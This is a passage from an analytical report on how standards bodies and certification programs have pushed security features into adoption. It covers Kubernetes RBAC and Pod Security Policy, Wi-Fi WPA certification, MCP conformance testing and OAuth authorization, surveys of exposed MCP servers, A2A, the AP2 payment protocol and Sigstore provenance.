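| 1.6 | March 2017 | Beta, on in kubeadm | Pod Security Policy in beta |
| 1.8 | September 2017 | Stable | Pod Security Policy in beta |
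| 1.21 | April 2021 | Stable | Pod Security Policy deprecated |
| 1.22 | August 2021 | Stable | Replacement in alpha |
| 1.23 | December 2021 | Stable | Replacement in beta |
| 1.25 | August 2022 | Stable | Pod Security Policy removed, replacement stable |

The switch to RBAC broke applications that relied on unrestricted permissions. For administrators who needed time to adapt, the project published a command that restored the old permissive behavior. Add-on developers also began shipping their software with the roles it needed, so administrators didn't have to write them.

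### Why Pod Security Policy failed

RBAC can stop someone from creating a pod, which is one or more packaged programs that run together, but it does not check the pod's settings. *PodSecurityPolicy Deprecation* (Sable, 2021) explained that a pod can be a simple web server or a command prompt with full control of the machine it runs on. Permission to create pods could therefore let someone take over the cluster.

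Pod Security Policy was meant to close this gap. It was a stripped-down version of a control in OpenShift, and engineers discussed the design for nine months before merging it in February 2016. Administrators wrote policies, such as a ban on pods that run with full privileges, and used RBAC to set who each policy applied to. Kubernetes rejected any pod that didn't comply.

A pod could run if either the user who created it or the account it ran under had permission to use a policy that allowed the pod. Administrators often couldn't tell which policy had let a pod run, and they could easily allow more than they intended.

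Introducing PSP on a working cluster was worse. If it was on without a policy, Kubernetes refused every pod. With no trial mode to show what would break, administrators had to write policies for everything before switching it on. Sable concluded that it was "impossible for PSP to ever be enabled by default". According to Kubernetes' *PodSecurityPolicy* (2022), PSP was also tested too little because it was opt-in, and other features frequently broke it. Add-ons came with RBAC roles, but few came with a ready-made policy.

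The replacement, Pod Security Admission, has three fixed levels. Privileged allows everything, Baseline blocks the best-known ways for a pod to take over its machine, and Restricted adds stricter rules based on good practice. An administrator picks a level for each namespace, a named division of the cluster, and chooses whether Kubernetes rejects offending pods, warns about them or records them in the audit log. The control is on in every standard cluster, but the default level is Privileged, which blocks nothing.

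The removal itself looks more like the retirement of a poor design than a sacrifice of safety for adoption. The people who retired the old control are the source for its flaws, but the flaws they describe are specific, and it had spent years in beta without becoming stable. Users had more than a year's notice and two releases in which both the old control and a beta of the new one were available. Those who needed finer rules than the new control's three levels could use outside tools such as Kyverno and Gatekeeper.

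The empty default is a better example of adoption pressure. Sable had written that the replacement was flexible enough to "eventually be active by default", and in a narrow sense it is, although the default restricts nothing. A default of Baseline would have stopped many network plug-ins, storage drivers and monitoring agents, which need deep access to the machine, until an administrator exempted them. A vendor can set a stricter default, as Red Hat does with OpenShift. OpenShift normally refuses to run containers as root, the Linux account with full control of the machine, and developers have complained for years that this makes popular software fail. Red Hat can keep the restriction because its customers will put up with these failures, but the Kubernetes project has to serve everyone.

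MCP hosts could copy the trial mode by warning about unsigned tool definitions for a year before refusing them. The warnings would show server developers what to fix.

### What the Kubernetes name guarantees

Kubernetes is open source, so anyone can change it and sell the result, but the Linux Foundation owns the trademark. Since November 2017, the CNCF has run a certification program called Certified Kubernetes. A vendor runs a public set of tests on its product and submits the results. If the product passes, the vendor may use the Certified Kubernetes logo and put "Kubernetes" in the product's name. The vendor must certify a newer version each year to keep these rights.

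Vendors can legally sell an uncertified product, but they cannot call it Kubernetes. This penalty matters when customers search for Kubernetes by name and want to be able to change suppliers. The certification program began with 32 products and now covers more than 100, including those of every major cloud company.

In 2018, the conformance tests covered only about 11% of the interface's endpoints, the operations that programs can call. The CNCF's governing board was willing to pay for the missing tests, but in return it asked the project to stop accepting new stable features without tests. Kubernetes' *Spotlight on SIG Architecture* (2023) reports that every eligible endpoint had a test by version 1.27. This is a rare case of a foundation's board using its budget to obtain a technical rule. The Agentic AI Foundation's board also controls a budget and could make a similar offer to MCP.

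Many security features are ineligible for Kubernetes conformance tests. The official rules admit only features that are both stable and non-optional. They exclude policy enforcement, anything that needs a non-default admission plug-in, and operational tools such as the server's own logs. They also exclude RBAC, because a cluster can use a different authorization system. In *Conformance*, a long-running issue about this problem, johnbelamaric writes that "RBAC is an optional feature."

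In principle, then, a cluster that gives every user full control could carry the Certified Kubernetes logo. The tests do cover some protections. For example, they check that a container set to run without special privileges does so. They don't check whether anyone chose that setting, so these protections are mandatory to implement but not on by default.

The exclusions have a decent reason. The program exists so that an application built on one vendor's product will run on another's, and that doesn't usually depend on how a cluster handles its other users. A bank may also have its own authorization system that is stricter than RBAC, and a test for RBAC would disqualify that system. But a program designed this way can't raise security across the market much, because the features that need outside pressure to be adopted are often optional.

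Contributors have for years discussed "conformance profiles" as a solution, which would let a vendor earn a separate certificate for a group of optional features, possibly including RBAC. In 2023, Riaan Kleinhans, who led the testing work, described profiles as unfinished. *KEP-1333*, an earlier plan to make the tests pass with all beta features switched off, explicitly deferred the question of stable but optional features.

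### AI conformance and graduation

In November 2025 the CNCF launched a second certificate, for platforms that run AI workloads. According to CNCF's *New initiative targets cloud native AI portability and reliability across environments* (2025), the aim was again consistency between vendors. To qualify, a platform must already be Certified Kubernetes, and the AI certificate lasts a year. The number of certified platforms rose from 18 at launch to 31 by March 2026.

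Under the security requirement that Microsoft (2025) describes, Kubernetes must allow only authorized containers to access accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models. This protects customers who share the hardware, but it doesn't limit what an AI agent can do with a company's files or require a record of what the agent did.

The March update added agents to the program's scope and said platforms should confine them using existing sandbox methods. The three new technical requirements it named covered network speed, routing requests to models and splitting a model's work between machines. CNCF (2026) planned tougher standards for sandboxing and data privacy, grouped under "Sovereign AI", for later that year. Google's *Kubernetes goes AI-First* (2026) also described stricter security as a future step.

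Vendors still assess themselves by filling in a checklist and linking to public documents. CNCF staff then review the submission, usually within ten business days, according to CNCF's *Kubernetes AI Conformance*. The foundation's chief technology officer, Chris Aniszczyk, credited the March update with "rigorous, automated verification", but the same announcement listed automated tests as a plan for 2026. In September the foundation was still accepting self-assessments, including one from Cozystack (2026), whose platform met all twelve requirements for version 1.35. By late October the group in charge had become a permanent part of the Kubernetes project's architecture group, according to Muñoz and Goyal's (2026) interview with its leaders, *From Working Group to SIG Architecture*. The move may help the group get the tests written.

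The CNCF also sets security conditions for its own projects. Projects enter at a trial level called the sandbox and can move up to incubating and then graduated. To graduate, a project must publish an independent security audit and fix any critical flaws. It also needs an OpenSSF badge for good development practices, such as a clear way to report vulnerabilities. Kubernetes graduated in March 2018, more than a year before the CNCF published the results of the project's first audit.

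Graduation conditions mostly concern how developers run a project, and a project can graduate even if RBAC or its equivalent is optional. But these conditions give a foundation some influence over projects it has already admitted, and the Agentic AI Foundation has few other sources of such influence. It could, for instance, reserve its highest status for protocols whose audits cover authorization on both sides of a connection.

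### The Wi-Fi logo

The Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group, has gone much further by requiring security features for its Wi-Fi Certified logo. It owns the logo, while a separate engineering body, the IEEE, writes the underlying standard. After researchers broke WEP, the original Wi-Fi encryption, the alliance began certifying a strong replacement, WPA2, in September 2004. From March 2006 it required WPA2 on all new devices carrying the logo. Its successor, WPA3, was optional for certification from June 2018 and compulsory for new devices from July 2020.

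Manufacturers had about eighteen months to prepare the first time and two years the second. The common deadline also meant that a company adding the new encryption didn't have to worry about certified rivals saving money by leaving it out. Uncertified manufacturers could still leave it out, but retailers and corporate buyers cared about the logo.

These rules required certified products to support encryption, but a café owner could still run an open network on a certified router, and WPA3 routers can accept older WPA2 devices. The alliance was stricter when regulators opened the 6 GHz band to Wi-Fi in 2020. Certified equipment can't use WPA2 there, which was easy to require because, as with WebRTC, there were no older products to support.

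Certification doesn't prove that the encryption is sound. In April 2019, while WPA3 was still optional, researchers published several flaws in it, including some that let an attacker recover a network's password. Manufacturers could fix these with software updates, and the alliance kept to its plan.

The CNCF could have set a date for requiring RBAC in the same way. It had the trademark and a test program, and by 2018 RBAC was stable and the largest cloud companies already offered it. But each certificate reflects what its buyers wanted. Wi-Fi buyers worried about strangers reading their traffic, while Kubernetes buyers mainly wanted to avoid being tied to one vendor.

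### What MCP tests

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a newer and much smaller conformance suite than Kubernetes, but its maintainers have made the suite part of the process for changing the protocol. Under SEP-2484, a proposal may need a conformance test before it becomes final. The proposal's sponsor must also complete a file that matches every MUST and SHOULD to a check or explains its exclusion. The maintainers expect this to expose weak coverage, since a proposal with ten MUSTs and eight exclusions will look suspicious.

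Many of the exclusions concern safety. Advice on hardening a product is exempt from testing, as are rules about what an application shows its user, so the dialog that SEP-1024 requires before a host installs a local server would need no test. A product that ignores a SHOULD that the suite can check gets a warning instead of a failure. SEP-2484 adds no security tests beyond those needed for a proposal's own MUSTs.

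The maintainers also decided not to let the people who run the tests judge whether a proposal's coverage is good enough, because that would give a veto to a group nobody had chosen to approve changes. The sponsor decides instead. This keeps authority in one place, but a sponsor who wants to finish a proposal has little reason to demand a difficult security test.

The same suite ranks MCP's official SDKs, or code libraries. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* requires a pass rate of 100% for Tier 1 and 80% for Tier 2, with no minimum for Tier 3. Maintainers of a Tier 1 library must also fix serious security flaws within seven days. If the library keeps failing the tests for four weeks, the working group that runs the tier system may demote it.

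In one respect, these rules are stricter than those for Certified Kubernetes. A Tier 1 library must include every non-experimental feature of the core protocol, even optional ones. Authorization is optional in MCP, but a library can't reach the top tier without supporting it. Extensions don't count toward any tier, so moving a safety feature out of the core also removes this pressure to implement it.

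Authorization accounts for 39 of the 50 client tests, so a library that ignored it could pass 22% at most. An audit in August 2026 placed the official PHP library in Tier 3, according to MCP PHP SDK's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*. The library passed only 10 of the client tests, and 38 of its 40 failures involved OAuth. The tests it still had to pass covered registration with a server, checks on who issued a token, and requests for wider scopes when a server refuses a call.

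The same library passed all 67 server tests. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework*, the suite's guide, lists a group of authorization tests for clients but none for servers. Someone proposed authorization tests for servers in January 2026 (discussed in Model Context Protocol, 2026), but the guide still didn't list them in June. The tests for authorization servers, the programs that issue tokens, have so far checked only the settings those servers publish.

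This gap is odd because a client that handles tokens badly may fail to connect, and its developer will soon hear about it, whereas a server without authorization still works. A test could easily catch missing authorization by calling a protected tool without a token and checking that the server refuses. As with RBAC, the test would need an exception for servers that legitimately use another method or offer only public information.

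### Deployed servers

A good library doesn't guarantee a good server, because the developer can leave authorization off. At a conference in April 2026, Dreyer (2026) presented Arcade's analysis of 41,924 MCP servers in *Rules Are Not Suggestions*. Arcade sells tools for running MCP servers. Only 6% of the servers met every requirement Arcade checked, and 85% failed at least two checks. More than 80% didn't check the Origin header, which identifies the website a request came from and helps stop a malicious page from sending commands to a server on the user's own computer.

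Arcade benefits if people think building a compliant server is hard, and the 94% figure is easy to misread. Some of the failures were badly formed descriptions of a tool's inputs, which are more a nuisance than a danger. By Dreyer's timeline, the Origin check had become mandatory only five months earlier, so many servers probably predated the rule. Still, the low rate of OAuth use in the study by Zhou and colleagues supports the same conclusion.

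Dreyer's explanation was that breaking the rules "has zero consequences". The proposed remedies included compliance grades, registries that test servers before listing them, and clients that refuse non-compliant servers. Another suggestion was to fix the libraries first, since 73% of the servers used one of three frameworks. That would probably achieve the most for the least effort. If those frameworks generated servers that required a token by default, most new servers would have authorization from the start, much as clusters created with kubeadm had RBAC.

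No foundation withholds a mark from a deployed server that fails the tests. Anyone may run the suite and publish a score, and the original plan for ranking SDKs included badges such as "90% MCP Compliant" (Model Context Protocol). But the working group that assigns tiers has no authority over outside libraries or the servers people build with them (Model Context Protocol). The developers of one independent server library ran the official tests in August 2026, and their *Conformance evidence* calls the results "evidence, not certification."

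The Agentic AI Foundation's first certification, the Model Context Protocol Associate (MCPA), is for people, not software. It launched in September 2026. Candidates take a two-hour, supervised multiple-choice exam, and security and governance make up 24% of it, according to Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Launches MCPA Certification to Validate MCP Expertise*. The exam may well teach some engineers to limit permissions properly, but it places no condition on the servers they build.

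A certificate for MCP servers could still follow. The CNCF introduced both its exam for Kubernetes administrators and Certified Kubernetes in 2017. As the owner of MCP's name, the Linux Foundation could set conditions for a "Certified MCP" logo without asking the core maintainers to change the protocol, as the Wi-Fi Alliance did when it required WPA2 without writing the standard. But if the foundation copied the Kubernetes rule against testing optional features, a server with no authorization could earn the logo.

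## Authorization scopes in agent protocols

Authorization is optional in MCP, so a server that lets anyone call its tools without a login or token still complies with the protocol. But a developer who follows MCP's official authorization scheme must meet dozens of strict requirements. People who know only one of these facts tend to describe MCP as much stricter or much looser than it is.

### From a refused request to a wider permission

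Take the assistant clearing old drafts out of a company file store, and suppose the file-store server requires a token. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, the chapter in force since July 2026, the first connection runs as follows:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it with the web's standard "unauthorized" code, 401. The refusal includes the address of a file about the server's login arrangements and the scope the client needs, `files:read`.
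2. The client fetches the file, which names an authorization server. This is the program that logs users in and issues tokens, and a different company may run it. The client records its name, called the issuer.
3. The client identifies itself, preferably by giving a web address where its maker has published its name and the addresses to which the login page may send users back.
4. The client makes up a random secret and opens the login page in the user's browser. Its request contains a fingerprint of the secret, the scope, and the address of the file-store server.
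5. The user logs in and sees a page asking whether the assistant may read files. If the user agrees, the browser carries a one-time code back to the client.
6. The client checks any issuer name in the reply against the one it recorded. It then exchanges the code for an access token, sending the original secret to prove that it started the process.
7. The client repeats its first request with the token. The server checks that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this server and no other.

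The assistant can now read the drafts but not delete them. If it tries to delete one, the server returns a 403 "forbidden" error that names the required scope, `files:write`. The client adds this to the scope it already had and sends the user back to the consent page. If the user agrees, the client gets a new token and retries the deletion.

The secret in step 4 is part of PKCE, a technique that prevents anyone who intercepts the code from using it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires clients to use PKCE and to stop if the authorization server doesn't advertise support for it. Tying the token to one server prevents a malicious server from using the token it receives to access other servers connected to the same assistant. Servers therefore MUST reject tokens issued for any other server, and MUST NOT pass a client's token on to another service.

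The rules on scopes are much less strict. A server SHOULD name the scope it needs, and a client SHOULD ask for no more than it needs. If the server names none, the client asks for every scope on the server's published list. The maintainers justified this in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) by saying that general-purpose clients usually don't know enough about a particular service to choose. The chapter doesn't require a server to offer more than one scope.

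The Model Context Protocol's tutorial sets up a single scope, `mcp:tools`, for all of a server's tools, and its sample code gives the token checker an empty list of required scopes. This is harmless in the tutorial, where the tools add and multiply numbers, but a developer who copied the code for a file store would require a login and put no limit on what the assistant could do afterwards. The protocol's strict requirements mostly protect tokens against theft and misuse, and the server's developer decides how much a token permits.

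### Optional, with strict rules inside

The chapter's first rule is that "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations." A product that supports authorization over the web SHOULD follow the official scheme, and the absolute requirements, marked MUST, apply only within that scheme. A server that accepts a fixed password-like key instead is ignoring a recommendation, not breaking an absolute requirement. A local server that communicates through standard input and output SHOULD NOT use the scheme and gets its credentials from its environment, such as a settings file.

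Researchers often miss the first rule, which made authorization optional in both the March 2025 text (Model Context Protocol) and the June 2025 text (Model Context Protocol, 2025). *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the June version mandates OAuth 2.1 for all hosted remote servers. Zhou and colleagues call OAuth the mandatory framework for web-based authentication since March 2025. The mistake is understandable, because many of the rules under the first one sound unconditional when quoted alone. One of them begins "MCP servers MUST implement OAuth 2.0 Protected Resource Metadata", which is the file in step 1.

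*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) makes the opposite mistake of claiming that MCP has no binding rules on who may call a tool. That was nearly true of MCP's first version, but it is no longer true of servers that adopt the authorization scheme.

The same paper gives a good reason not to require OAuth everywhere. A company's data warehouse may use OAuth, while its automation software accepts only a fixed key and its monitoring server needs no login. One server may also have to handle both employees and programs that run overnight. Requiring OAuth would make some of these servers nonconforming, as well as hobbyists' weather servers.

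The maintainers could write a narrower rule. Their tutorial already says authorization is "strongly recommended" for servers that hold users' emails or documents, need a user's consent, or have to record who did what. The rule could say that such servers MUST authenticate their callers by some method, and exempt the weather server. It would be hard to enforce because a tester can't always tell from outside which tools access private data.

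### Five versions and two owners

Anthropic owned MCP when its engineers built most of the authorization scheme. The Agentic AI Foundation has owned it for one release.

| Version | Owner | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic | Left out of the core, so clients and servers could arrange their own |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Optional OAuth 2.1 scheme added, with PKCE required inside it |
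| June 2025 | Anthropic | Clients must name the server a token is for, and servers must check it |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | Wider scopes requested step by step; automatic client registration lowered from SHOULD to MAY |
| July 2026 | Agentic AI Foundation | Clients must check the issuer and keep each issuer's credentials separate; automatic registration deprecated |

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024) said the maintainers were considering ways to add authorization later, and they added it within five months. The June version then closed a serious gap by tying tokens to servers. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) says this is meant to stop malicious servers from obtaining tokens.

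Dynamic client registration, which lets clients sign up automatically, is the clearest sign of adoption pressure. In March 2025 the maintainers called it "crucial", partly because registering by hand "would create friction for users". But an endpoint open to any client is also open to attackers, and the most common flaws that Zhou and colleagues later found came from registration. In November 2025 the maintainers made the published web address in step 3 the preferred method, and in July 2026 they deprecated dynamic registration.

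*Client Registration and Enterprise Management in the November 2025 MCP Authorization Spec* (Parecki, 2025) describes months of work to make the November version suit enterprises as well as hobbyists. The new version also relaxed a rule so that a server no longer had to give the address of its login file when it refused a request, provided it put the file in a predictable place (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2025). This made the developer's job easier without weakening any check on the token.

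The foundation's first release continued in the same direction. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) counts six refinements and notes that none is a fundamentally new idea in OAuth. The new authorization MUSTs in Model Context Protocol's official list of changes, *Key Changes*, all apply to clients. There are far fewer clients than servers, and shared libraries can do most of the checking for them. The maintainers could therefore tighten security without making servers harder to build.

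The issuer check is an example of a requirement being introduced gradually. It counters an attack in which a client uses several authorization servers and a malicious one tries to trick it into handing over an authorization code issued by another server. If every reply carried its issuer's name, the client could detect the mismatch.

For now, including the name in replies is only a SHOULD for authorization servers. Clients MUST check the name when it is present, and MUST reject a reply without it if the server has advertised that it always includes one. If the server neither advertises nor sends the name, the client proceeds without the protection. The maintainers expect a future version to change the SHOULD to a MUST, but they haven't set a date. The delay makes sense because many authorization servers are general-purpose products that companies bought long before MCP existed, and suddenly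 refusing them would lock out their users.

The foundation is hard to credit with these improvements, since largely the same maintainers wrote the text before and after the handover. But there is no sign that the handover led them to weaken authorization, which stayed OPTIONAL under both owners.

### Two surveys of live servers

Two studies in 2026 measured how many MCP servers on the public internet use authorization. Their headline figures, 41% without authentication and 92% without OAuth, measure different things, so they don't contradict each other.

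| | Zhou and colleagues | *Exposed by Design* |
|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2026 | August 2026 |
| Where the servers came from | Two search engines for internet-connected machines | Eleven sources, including code-sharing sites and MCP directories |
| Servers behind the OAuth figure | 7,973 | 414 |
| Servers without OAuth | 70% | 92% |
| Servers that required no credential | 41% | 23% of 464 servers in one scan |

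Zhou and colleagues started with 28,715 possible addresses and sent each one MCP's opening message. Of the 7,973 that answered like an MCP server, 40.55% required no credential, 30.45% (2,428) used OAuth, and the rest relied on fixed keys. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found one that wasn't an MCP server.

*Exposed by Design* reports four scans of the internet that one researcher, Nicolás Padilla, ran in July. Padilla confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 of them. Some of the 380 servers without OAuth used fixed keys, so, to be fair, this group should be compared with the 70% of servers in the first study that lacked OAuth.

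Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how Padilla chose the servers. The scanner confirmed a server only if it answered the opening message successfully, so it left out servers that replied with an authentication error, as one that demands an OAuth token from the start would. If about four-fifths of the OAuth servers in the first study had dropped out for this reason, and no other servers had, 92% of the rest would have lacked OAuth. This is only an illustration, because the two studies also used different sources and dates, but it shows that the selection rule alone could account for the gap.

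The 41% figure also needs careful interpretation. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them. However, one server exposed more than 5,000 company records, including customers' names and home addresses. Its owner had meant it for internal use, and Schiller's IETF policy had warned about this kind of mistake.

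Many of the servers Padilla scanned were also short-lived. Of the 464 servers in the third scan, 193 had disappeared three days later. But Padilla also counted 687 tools that advertised the ability to run commands on the server's machine without requiring a credential. Padilla identified these tools from their names and descriptions, so some may do less than they advertise.

#### Flaws in servers that use OAuth

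Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. In 114 servers, an anonymous client could register any return address, which could let an attacker receive a user's login code. In 81, the authorization server accepted logins without PKCE or with a weakened form of it.

These 119 servers weren't a random sample. The researchers needed servers that let a client register automatically, and only 1,118 of the 2,428 did. They then removed duplicates and servers they couldn't test. They excluded 316 because of strict corporate access controls. The sample therefore includes only servers with the riskiest registration method, and probably leaves out many of the best-protected ones. OAuth is also hard to implement correctly elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 of 100 OAuth login providers left at least one known threat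 unaddressed.

Still, the PKCE result suggests that stricter wording would not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues want the maintainers to raise PKCE enforcement to a MUST, but MCP already requires clients to use PKCE and authorization servers to implement OAuth 2.1, which requires them to enforce PKCE for clients that run on users' machines. The developers of those 81 servers ignored an existing rule, and the official conformance suite wouldn't have caught them because it has no authorization tests for servers.

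Defaults may do more to spread authorization. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* found that 35% of servers were open, except among those hosted by Smithery, a company that runs MCP servers for developers, where none were. Smithery puts a shared login system in front of every server, so its customers get authorization without building it. This is a convincing explanation for the difference, though the 35% may rest on a small sample, since the study collected detailed data on only seven open servers. Padilla recommends a similar default for MCP's libraries, with OAuth on for every web server unless a developer deliberately switches it off.

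Neither survey could include servers on users' own computers or inside company networks, and Padilla suggests that local servers may be the majority. Companies may protect internal servers better than public ones because they have staff to manage logins, or less well because they trust everyone on the network, and the public figures don't show which is true.

### The dispute over bearer tokens

MCP's scheme uses bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. They come from OAuth 2.0, where they caused one of the IETF's best-known disputes.

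In OAuth 1.0, an application signed each request with a secret that it never sent, so someone who copied a request couldn't use it to make a new one. Developers hated the signatures because the slightest difference in how the two sides formatted a request made the signature fail. Engineers at Google, Microsoft and Yahoo promoted a simpler design, in which the application attached a token and relied on an encrypted connection to hide it. OAuth 2.0 followed that approach.

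Eran Hammer had edited OAuth 1.0 and was the lead author of OAuth 2.0. In July 2012, after three years of work on the new version, he resigned, removed his name from the document and left the working group. In his blog post *OAuth 2.0 and the Road to Hell*, he argued that the new version was more complex and less secure than the old one. He blamed the demands of enterprise software companies for turning a protocol into a loose framework full of options. He wrote that an expert could build something secure with it, but most developers probably wouldn't.

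The IETF published OAuth 2.0 that October anyway, and it became the standard way to connect online accounts. Its supporters had a reasonable case, since signatures that developers get wrong don't protect anyone, and the companion standard for bearer tokens required encrypted connections. But encryption protects a token only while it travels. It doesn't help if a server writes the token to a log file that someone later steals, or if the recipient is dishonest.

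The IETF has since moved some way towards Hammer's position. In January 2025 it published RFC 9700, a guide to OAuth security based on more than a decade of attacks. The guide bans one of the original ways to get a token, in which users type their password into the application, and discourages another that exposes tokens in web addresses. It requires PKCE for applications that can't store a secret securely. It also recommends that each token work only at one server and only for the client that received it.

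With OAuth, as with IPsec, the IETF gave up a protection to make a protocol easier to use. Unlike IPsec, OAuth then became enormously popular, and the protection came back as a recommendation over twelve years later. Whether this was a good tradeoff depends on how much harm stolen tokens did in the meantime, which nobody has measured well.

MCP's maintainers learned from some of this. For instance, RFC 9700 only recommends restricting a token to one server, whereas MCP requires its servers to enforce the restriction. But MCP still relies on bearer tokens, and the restriction is awkward to implement with older authorization servers. Clients must name the intended server even if the authorization server ignores that information, and the developer then has to find another way to mark tokens correctly. The official tutorial does this with a fixed setting that it warns against using in production.

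### Agents with no one at the browser

The consent page in step 5 needs a person to read it, but the maintainers acknowledge in their November 2026 roadmap that this is increasingly unrealistic. An agent may run overnight in a data center, act for a sleeping user, or start other agents that should have less authority than it has. Existing servers deal with this through pasted keys and tokens that can be renewed for a long time, according to Model Context Protocol, and both are attractive to thieves.

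The roadmap's first solution is DPoP, which the IETF standardized in 2023. The client creates a key pair and keeps the private key. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. For each request, the client signs a short statement containing the web address, the time and a number it never reuses. The server receiving the request checks the signature against the fingerprint. A thief who finds the token in a log can't produce a valid statement without the private key.

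DPoP restores most of what OAuth 1.0's signatures offered, in a simpler format that is easier to implement correctly. It doesn't help if an attacker controls the agent or the agent misuses a token the user gave it. The maintainers plan to finish MCP's DPoP specification and push for widespread adoption, but the roadmap has no date for making it mandatory.

A new working group on agent identity is supposed to handle the rest. One proposal would let a cloud provider vouch for an agent running on its machines, so that the agent needs no stored password. Another uses an IETF token-exchange method that could give a subordinate agent a token with a narrower scope. The group will coordinate with two IETF working groups instead of inventing its own methods.

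MCP has an official extension for companies, Enterprise-Managed Authorization. An employer's login system issues a signed statement about an employee, and the client exchanges it for a token at each server. Employees no longer have to approve every connection, because an administrator has decided in advance what they may use. This is convenient and probably safer than asking people to judge dozens of consent pages, but the person whose files are being accessed may never be asked for consent.

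The Model Context Protocol also lists an extension for programs that log in as themselves, with no user involved. In March 2025, the core text described this as one of two ordinary ways to obtain a token. This suits agents that run overnight, but a client that implements only the current core doesn't have to support it. An agent's developer may then fall back on pasted keys, which the roadmap identifies as a problem.

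The maintainers are also discussing a way to prove that a human is present, which would let a server treat an interactive assistant differently from an unattended agent. They haven't committed to it.

### How A2A differs

A2A is stricter than MCP about requiring servers to authenticate callers, but it gives them more freedom in how they do it. An early version of the A2A Protocol required servers to authenticate every incoming request. Version 1.0 keeps that rule, which AI Era's *A2A Protocol* quotes, and adds that production systems MUST use encrypted connections.

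Each A2A agent's card lists its credential requirements, which can include fixed keys, OAuth tokens or several other methods. A2A leaves it to the client's developer to obtain the right credential beforehand, while MCP specifies this step in great detail. Red Hat (2025) notes that developers must not publish credentials in the card itself.

Version 1.0 also covers what a caller may do after logging in. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) cites a section that requires an authorization check on every operation. An agent that requests another agent's task list must see only the tasks it has permission to see. If it requests a particular task, the server must check permission before looking the task up, since even an error message could reveal that the task exists.

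These rules come from a neutral foundation, since Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation before the maintainers released version 1.0. A protocol hosted by a foundation can therefore make authorization mandatory, at least in its specification, without losing its backers.

This requirement was easier for A2A to adopt than for MCP. An agent that works for several clients has to know who is calling to keep their tasks apart, so the check benefits the agent's own operator. Companies that offer agents to other companies usually have login systems already, and any common method meets the requirement. MCP has many small servers that return the same public information to everyone, and their developers would gain nothing from a login.

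A2A's requirement may also be weaker than it sounds. The server must authenticate callers according to the requirements declared in its agent's card, so if the card lists none, the server arguably has nothing to enforce. Neither survey of MCP servers covered A2A, so they don't show whether its stricter wording has led to stricter practice.

### Payments, where someone has to cover the loss

If an assistant buys the wrong sofa, a bank, a shop or the customer will lose money, and they will dispute who should bear the loss. The companies involved therefore have a stronger reason to want proof of what the customer authorized than a company that builds a file-store server, which usually doesn't pay when an assistant deletes the wrong files.

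In September 2025, Google and more than 60 partners, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which can work alongside MCP and A2A. A scope such as "may make payments" would be far too broad, because it limits neither the price nor the seller. AP2 instead uses signed statements called mandates.

When the customer is present, the shop signs the contents and price of the cart, and the customer approves exactly that cart with a key stored on their device. A customer who will be away signs an instruction in advance, such as to buy a particular pair of concert tickets for no more than $200 before Friday. The bank and the card network receive a separate mandate showing that an agent took part in the purchase.

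Card networks have used liability rules before to get shops to adopt security features. In October 2015, they made US shops that couldn't read chip cards responsible for much of the counterfeit fraud that banks had previously covered. This gave shops a financial reason to replace old terminals, so the networks didn't have to ban them. The networks could do the same for agent purchases by making a shop cover disputed ones unless it can produce a valid mandate. Shops would then insist on mandates even if the protocol made them optional.

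A neutral foundation can't make authorization mandatory on its own, because it isn't a party to the contracts that decide who pays for losses. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) supplies evidence that a user authorized a purchase, and the card networks' rules determine how that evidence affects who pays if the purchase is disputed. A comparable arrangement for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) would need customers to require authorization in their contracts with software suppliers, or insurers to charge more to cover servers without it.

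Liability can also create the wrong incentive. If banks treat a signed mandate as conclusive, customers could have to prove the bank wrong, as the British cash machine users Anderson described did. A mandate proves that someone approved a purchase on the customer's device, but the customer may have misunderstood the agent's summary, or a dishonest website may have misled the agent. Instructions signed in advance are even more open to dispute, since an agent asked for "good seats" can buy seats that fit those words but aren't what the customer wanted.

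## Provenance of software, models and content: OpenSSF and related bodies

Provenance records can show a company installing a file-store server who wrote it and whether the program matches the source code its developers published. An authorization scope only limits what callers can do with the server. OpenSSF and related projects have made provenance records easy to produce for ordinary software, and other groups are applying similar methods to AI models, agents and photographs. But hardly any software rejects an artifact without one.

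### From source code to installed package

Suppose the server's developers write it in Python, keep the source on GitHub and release it on PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. They use trusted publishing, in which PyPI accepts uploads from one named build workflow, so nobody has to store a password-like upload token. The signing tools come from Sigstore, an OpenSSF project whose components *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) describes. A release runs as follows:

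1. GitHub's build service fetches one exact version of the source, called a commit, follows the project's build instructions and produces the package file.
2. The workflow creates a temporary key and presents an identity token from GitHub. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that links the key to the workflow.
3. The workflow signs a statement and throws the key away. The statement contains a hash of the package, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Together with its certificate, it identifies the repository, commit and workflow.
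4. Rekor, Sigstore's public log, records the signature, so a project can look for signatures it never meant to make.
5. PyPI checks the attestation when it receives the package, and publishes both.
6. The installer recomputes the hash, checks the signature and the log entry, and compares the repository in the certificate with the one it expects.

Most installers skip step 6.

Developers used to sign packages with long-lived keys that they had to guard and could easily lose. With Sigstore, they have no key to look after. According to Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024), developers who already used trusted publishing probably wouldn't have to change anything to start producing attestations.

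### What a valid signature leaves open

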